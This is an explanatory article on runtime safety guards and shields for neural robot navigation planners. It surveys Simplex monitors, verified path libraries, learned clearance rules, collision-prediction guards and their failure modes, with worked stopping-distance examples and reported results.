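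Han and colleagues ran NeuPAN, which needs no map, on a wheeled robot, a wheel-legged robot and a passenger car, in settings including an office, a corridor and a car park. The wheel-legged robot drove through gaps with apparently less than 6 cm to spare, which is close to the conditions in the BARN finals. Han and colleagues also report that NeuPAN had higher success rates and shorter travel times in simulated benchmarks than the other systems they tested. Engineers can adjust the planner's parameters by backpropagation, which might replace some of BARN teams' manual tuning if they have training data resembling the new course.

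## A neural planner with a safety check at run time

A planner that nobody can verify may still be usable if a second, simpler component, called a runtime guard or shield, checks the movements it chooses while the robot drives. The KAIST robot had one in the 2024 BARN finals, and the safety-rated laser scanner on a warehouse truck does a similar job by cutting drive power.

Many guards follow the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in control. The safe controller has to keep the robot safe, but it doesn't have to be able to do the robot's job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*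 (2026) points out. On a delivery robot, it might only brake.

### A proof that ignores the planner

Suppose a robot drives at up to 1 m/s, receives a new command every 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s². The guard allows another 0.2 seconds at full speed only if the nearest obstacle ahead is at least

$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m = 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 \text{ m}$$

away. This is the warehouse truck's stopping distance again, with the time T between commands in place of the reaction time and an added margin m of 0.1 m. At 0.9 m from a wall, the guard lets the planner continue, which brings the robot to 0.7 m. The guard then brakes, and the robot stops 0.2 m from the wall.

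Every command that the guard allows leaves enough room to brake before the next one, so the robot can't drive into a stationary obstacle ahead, whatever the planner commands. As with the truck's scanner, the proof of this doesn't involve the planner, so it still holds after the manufacturer retrains it. The main argument for guards is that only the guard, which is small, needs a proof. But the proof assumes that the distance reading is right, that the brakes work as modelled and that the obstacle stays still.

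A safety check that can only brake leaves the robot stopped in front of an obstacle. Researchers have therefore built checks that can also provide an alternative movement, which is harder to prove safe than braking.

### Driving only along verified paths

Generative planners, such as diffusion models, can produce many different paths for the same task, but they often have millions of parameters, far too many for current verification tools. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) verifies the paths instead of the planner. Its method, SaGe-MP, has five steps.

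1. The planner produces a path, and a program discards it if it crosses an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. A small neural network, the tracking controller, steers the robot along the path. At each time step it receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points on the path. In most tests it had two hidden layers of eight units each.
3. With the path fixed, a verifier calculates a box for each of the next 100 time steps. The box contains every state the robot could reach from any start in a small region, under any disturbance up to a stated size.
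4. If every box is clear of obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, the program adds the path and its boxes to a library.
5. When the robot runs, the planner produces a new path, and the robot follows the most similar path in the library.

The planner can therefore influence which verified path the robot takes, but can't send it anywhere else. Nath and colleagues also prove that a larger library lets the robot follow the planner more closely. If the planner has a probability p of producing a path close to the one it now proposes, a library built from n samples contains a close match with probability at least 1 − e^(−pn). With p = 0.1, 30 samples give at least a 95 per cent chance of a close match. This result assumes that there are no disturbances and that the nearby paths also pass verification.

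The table shows how often simulated robots stayed safe. The drone moved in two dimensions, and flow matching is a relative of diffusion.

| Planner and robot | Planner's path alone (%) | With tracking controller (%) | Verified paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, drone | 78.5 | 94.4 | Proved safe |
| Flow matching, drone | 68.5 | 81.5 | Proved safe |
| Vision-language model, wheeled robot | – | 16 | Proved safe |

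The tracking controller alone removed many of the drone's failures. It helped little with the vision-language model, whose paths often crossed obstacles, so the improvement there came from discarding bad paths.

Nath and colleagues also compared verification with random testing. A million simulations of one drone path produced seven collisions, whereas the verifier's boxes overlapped the obstacle immediately. At that rate, a test of 100,000 runs would have had about an even chance of finding no collisions. In another test, a guard based on a learned barrier function kept a wheeled robot safe in only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 runs, because training had enforced the barrier's conditions only at sampled states.

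Each proof took one to two minutes for the wheeled robot and 36 minutes for a drone in three dimensions, so engineers have to prepare the library in advance. A program can then check the stored boxes against new obstacle positions in about 0.12 seconds.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro produced paths for a physical wheeled robot from a picture of the scene and a written instruction. The robot stayed inside the calculated boxes in both examples that Nath and colleagues describe. This suggests that their model of the robot's motion was accurate enough in those cases, but two examples are too few to establish a failure rate.

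The proof covers every sequence of disturbances within the bound, including a steady push in one direction, which did more harm than gusts in Zlotnikov and colleagues' tests. The proof does not cover a drifting position estimate, because the calculation gives the tracking controller the robot's true state at every step.

### Rules learned from people driving robots

A library of verified paths is hard to use among people, because they move away from the positions used in verification. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) includes a shield that predicts where people will walk and checks each action against written rules.

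The rules come from recordings of people driving robots along pavements by remote control. These recordings contain only acceptable driving, so Nukapotula and colleagues altered them to create bad examples, such as the robot speeding or getting too close to someone. A search program then looked for a formula that separated the two sets. It found 17 rules in signal temporal logic, which an engineer can read one by one. One requires a clearance of at least 0.48 m at all times. Another raises this to 0.6 m unless the robot detects at least three people around it.

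At each step of a simulated run, the shield works as follows.

1. It takes the action that the policy proposes: stop, move forward, turn left or turn right.
2. It predicts the result and calculates by how much the robot would keep or break the rules.
3. It blocks the action if the robot would break a rule and would also come within 1 m of a person or obstacle in the next five steps.
4. It then simulates all four actions, assuming that people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, and picks the one with the best margin.

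Nukapotula and colleagues tested the shield on two policies trained without it, in 1,839 simulated runs each. One policy, PointNav, is a large pretrained network with a memory, and the other is a small network trained to imitate PointNav. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision with a person.

| Cause | PointNav | PointNav with shield | Small network | Small network with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
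| Person ahead, so a stop would have prevented contact | 241 | 44 | 209 | 14 |
| Person crossing from the side or behind | 455 | 297 | 344 | 81 |
| Total | 696 | 341 | 553 | 95 |

In a separate evaluation of the same policies, the shield changed the success rates by about one percentage point or less, so the robots did not avoid collisions simply by abandoning the task.

In most of PointNav's remaining collisions, a person crossed the robot's path from the side or behind. The shield's prediction is wrong if that person turns or speeds up, and five steps may be too little warning. The simulator records a collision only when the robot tries to move, so it doesn't count cases where someone walks into a stopped robot. This favours any shield that stops often.

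In these tests, the simulator gave the shield everyone's true position, but PointNav still drove into 44 people who were ahead of it. The rules are also incomplete. When Nukapotula and colleagues checked them against simulated runs without the shield, the rules flagged only 52 per cent of 1,696 contacts with people and wrongly flagged 22 per cent of 2,599 moments without contact. Proving that the robot always obeys the 17 rules would therefore not prove that it never hits anyone.

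A shield can also make the planner it protects less successful. PointNav's choices depend on its recent actions, so when the shield replaced some of those actions, the policy faced situations unlike its training. This lowered its success rate by 4.3 points until Nukapotula and colleagues made the shield favour the policy's own action when the alternative was only slightly safer.

The full EvoPlan system also ran on a Clearpath Jackal in an office. It reacted to clearance violations in a median of 0.22 seconds and made no contact even at its closest approach to a person. But a simple monitor with a fixed 1 m clearance replaced the 17 rules in these runs, so the rules remain untested on the robot.

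### What predicts a collision

If a planner's own scores showed when it was about to make a mistake, a safety check might not need rules about people or obstacles. Pham and colleagues, who found that many successful runs involved contact, tested this on six instruction-following systems. They measured how well different signals predicted a collision within the next three movements. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a random risky moment above a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

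On the main set of instructions, signals from the planners' scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.67. The same signal could rise before a collision in one system and fall in another, so engineers would have to calibrate it for each planner. Distances from depth images scored 0.76 to 0.83. The robot's movement history scored 0.86 to 0.98, mostly because a robot that has hit something often pushes against it again. Movement history can't predict the first contact at a new place, but depth distances still scored 0.71 to 0.85 on these first contacts.

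Taking the planner's next-best action wouldn't have helped much either. In the systems that scored several actions, at most 4 per cent of risky decisions had a safe alternative with a similar score.

Pham and colleagues' guard therefore does not use the scores and instead checks every forward step. It blocks the step if an earlier attempt to move forward from the same place and heading moved the robot less than 1 cm, or if the depth image shows that the step would leave the robot less than 5 cm from an obstacle. After blocking a step, the guard turns the robot to the nearest heading with a clear path, moves it one step and returns control to the planner.

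The guard starts letting steps through after three depth warnings in a row, or 12 in one run, to keep the robot from getting trapped. Pham and colleagues therefore call it a heuristic without a formal guarantee. The table shows its results on 1,839 simulated runs per system, with sliding along walls turned off. Each cell gives the figure without the guard, then with it.

| System | Success (%) | Success without any contact (%) | Colliding steps per run |
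|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5 → 57.4 | 29.1 → 39.2 | 18.1 → 3.2 |
| ETPNav | 41.5 → 52.2 | 28.3 → 37.9 | 21.1 → 3.0 |
| OmniNav | 31.4 → 60.7 | 16.2 → 27.0 | 18.7 → 7.1 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7 → 50.1 | 22.8 → 29.7 | 201.5 → 6.8 |
| CMA | 12.1 → 24.7 | 9.3 → 12.7 | 299.8 → 6.3 |

Most of the extra successes came from freeing robots that would otherwise have kept pushing against the same obstacle. With sliding turned on, the guard barely changed the success rate but raised success without contact by 4.1 to 12.4 points in the four systems tested.

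The number of colliding steps overstates how much the guard would help a person in the robot's way, because the guard often turned one long push into several short contacts. The average number of separate collisions per run rose from 3.4 to 6.3 for OmniNav, and it also rose for ETPNav and CMA. More than half of OmniNav's successful runs with the guard still included contact. Between 49 and 62 per cent of the remaining colliding steps occurred during the guard's escape movements, when the robot hit a boundary that the depth images didn't show.

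Better perception could prevent many of these contacts. When Pham and colleagues gave the guard perfect knowledge of where ETP-R1 could move, the rate of success without contact rose from 39.2 to 61.3 per cent. They did not test the guard with moving people or on a physical robot.

### Steering around what the camera network doesn't recognise

Another way to prevent mistakes is to detect when the robot is looking at something that wasn't in its perception network's training data. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) does this for a simulated lunar vehicle. The vehicle's perception network was trained to classify terrain, such as smooth ground and crater edges, but its training data included no astronauts or ladders.

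Pohland and Tomlin trained a second network on the same images to reconstruct a whole image. If the reconstruction is poor, the image is probably unfamiliar. They combined the quality of the reconstruction with the perception network's confidence to estimate the probability that the perception network's classification is right. Another network fills in missing regions of an image, which gives a separate score for each region. The planner samples possible paths, rejects any that cross a region with too low a score, and takes the best one left. If none is left, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away.

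The table compares three of their planners over 50 runs each. A run could count as a success even if the vehicle had hit something.

| Information about unfamiliar objects | Reached goal (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Collided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 38 | 70 |
| One score for the whole image | 10 | 90 | 4 |
| Whole-image score and regional scores | 100 | 0 | 4 |

With only the whole-image score, the vehicle backed away whenever something in view was unfamiliar, even if the way past it was clear. The regional scores let it steer around such objects. The result is encouraging, but with two collisions in 50 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 14 per cent.

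The scores come from neural networks, so they can be wrong too. The vehicle has no visual memory, and Pohland and Tomlin report that it hit objects outside its camera's narrow view. The method would probably also miss a biased position estimate, since the camera images would still look familiar.

### Letting a network choose the planner

A robot can also switch between two complete planners. *Learning whom to trust in navigation* (Dey, Sadek and colleagues, 2023) combines a classical planner, which builds an occupancy map from depth images, with an end-to-end neural planner. A third network uses the camera images to choose between them at every step. It might learn, for example, that the depth camera maps high chairs badly and that the neural planner does better near them.

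They trained the third network by reinforcement learning, rewarding progress towards the goal. The training used buildings that the neural planner had not seen in its own training, so that the network would not learn to rely on that planner too much. The neural planner receives every action the robot takes, including those the classical planner chose, which keeps its memory accurate. This avoids a problem like the one that EvoPlan's shield caused in PointNav. Dey and colleagues report significant gains, especially on a physical LoCoBot.

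This may make a better navigator, but a neural network trained for progress makes the decision, so the design doesn't provide the guarantee that a guard is meant to give. *Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception through Environment Prediction* (2024) objects that a neural switch can cause its own trust issues and proposes a hand-written rule. The robot uses the Dynamic Window Approach, a classical planner, until an unexpected obstacle appears on its path, and then switches to a learned planner. *Hybrid Classical/RL Local Planner for Ground Robot Navigation* (2024) explains that the robot switches because the learned planner handles unexpected and moving obstacles better, while the classical one follows a planned route better.

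An engineer can read that rule, and it may well prevent more collisions than the classical planner would. But it gives control to the neural planner, which nobody has verified, when the robot is in most danger. A Simplex monitor takes control away from the neural planner in that situation.

### When the guard has the wrong information

A guard that uses the same sensors as the planner can fail when the planner does. If the braking guard's laser overstates every distance by 0.3 m, a wall 0.6 m away appears to be 0.9 m away, so the guard lets the robot continue at 1 m/s for another 0.2 seconds. The robot then brakes with 0.4 m left and hits the wall at 0.45 m/s, even though the guard followed its rule exactly.

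A second sensor of a different type would help, because the same fault is less likely to affect both. A guard's reliability also depends on what it measures. The braking guard uses the current distance to an obstacle, so drift in the robot's estimated position doesn't affect it. SaGe-MP relies on the robot's estimated position on a verified path, so drift could take the robot outside its boxes without the controller detecting it. Pham and colleagues' guard matches earlier positions to within 1 cm, and they acknowledge that drift can make this matching less reliable. On a real robot, wheels spinning against a chair leg might also register as movement, so the guard would not record that the robot was stuck.

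The guard's model of the robot can be wrong as well. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the braking guard still starts braking 0.7 m from the wall, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.55 m/s. An engineer can design the guard for the worst floor the robot will meet, but it will then brake earlier on every other floor.

### Unsafe stops and blocked progress

For a drone or a car in fast traffic, the safe controller has to do more than brake. Engineers must prove that it can recover from any state within some region, and the monitor must switch to it before the machine leaves that region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the size of this region limits how freely the untrusted controller can act. Their design for mobile robots enlarges the region by switching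 between several safe controllers. They report that it stayed safe when they injected faults.

Sometimes the robot has no safe move. In one of five simulated factory missions with EvoPlan, the robot met a dense group of pedestrians, could not find an acceptable new route within its planning budget, and collided. With 50 pedestrians in the factory, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

A guard can also be so strict that the robot achieves nothing, as happened to Pohland and Tomlin's vehicle when it used only the whole-image score. A guard that enforced EvoPlan's 0.48 m clearance everywhere would stop a robot from passing through a 0.9 m doorway, because 0.48 m on each side adds up to 0.96 m. Jäger and colleagues add that filters which correct individual commands can cause chattering, where the robot's commands switch rapidly back and forth.

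*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such filters check local safety but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. For example, a robot with a limited battery might avoid every obstacle but run out of power in front of a lift.

### What a readable planner adds

A readable planner can still be useful when a guard prevents collisions whatever the planner does, because the guard only blocks movements and something else has to choose what the robot does next.

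Suppose the laser detects a wall, so the guard blocks a forward move that CALVIN has chosen. Software could then reduce to zero CALVIN's estimate that the move is possible. Further sweeps of value iteration would spread the change to the surrounding cells, so the robot could plan a way around the wall. An end-to-end network has no equivalent number to change, and it may output the same move again when it is given the same image.

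EvoPlan does something similar with its task planner, which works from a list of written facts. When the robot can't complete a movement, the software records that the route is blocked and plans again. Replanning took a median of 18 seconds on the physical robot, partly because the planner relied on a remote language model.

A readable planner can also help engineers reduce interventions. If the guard keeps blocking a delivery robot beside one shelf, an engineer can look for the cause in the planner's reward and value maps.

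Readability matters most for hazards that the guard can't detect, such as an overhanging load above a laser scanner's beam. If cameras are meant to detect such loads, an engineer can check whether the load appears on a readable planner's map and whether the planned route avoids it.
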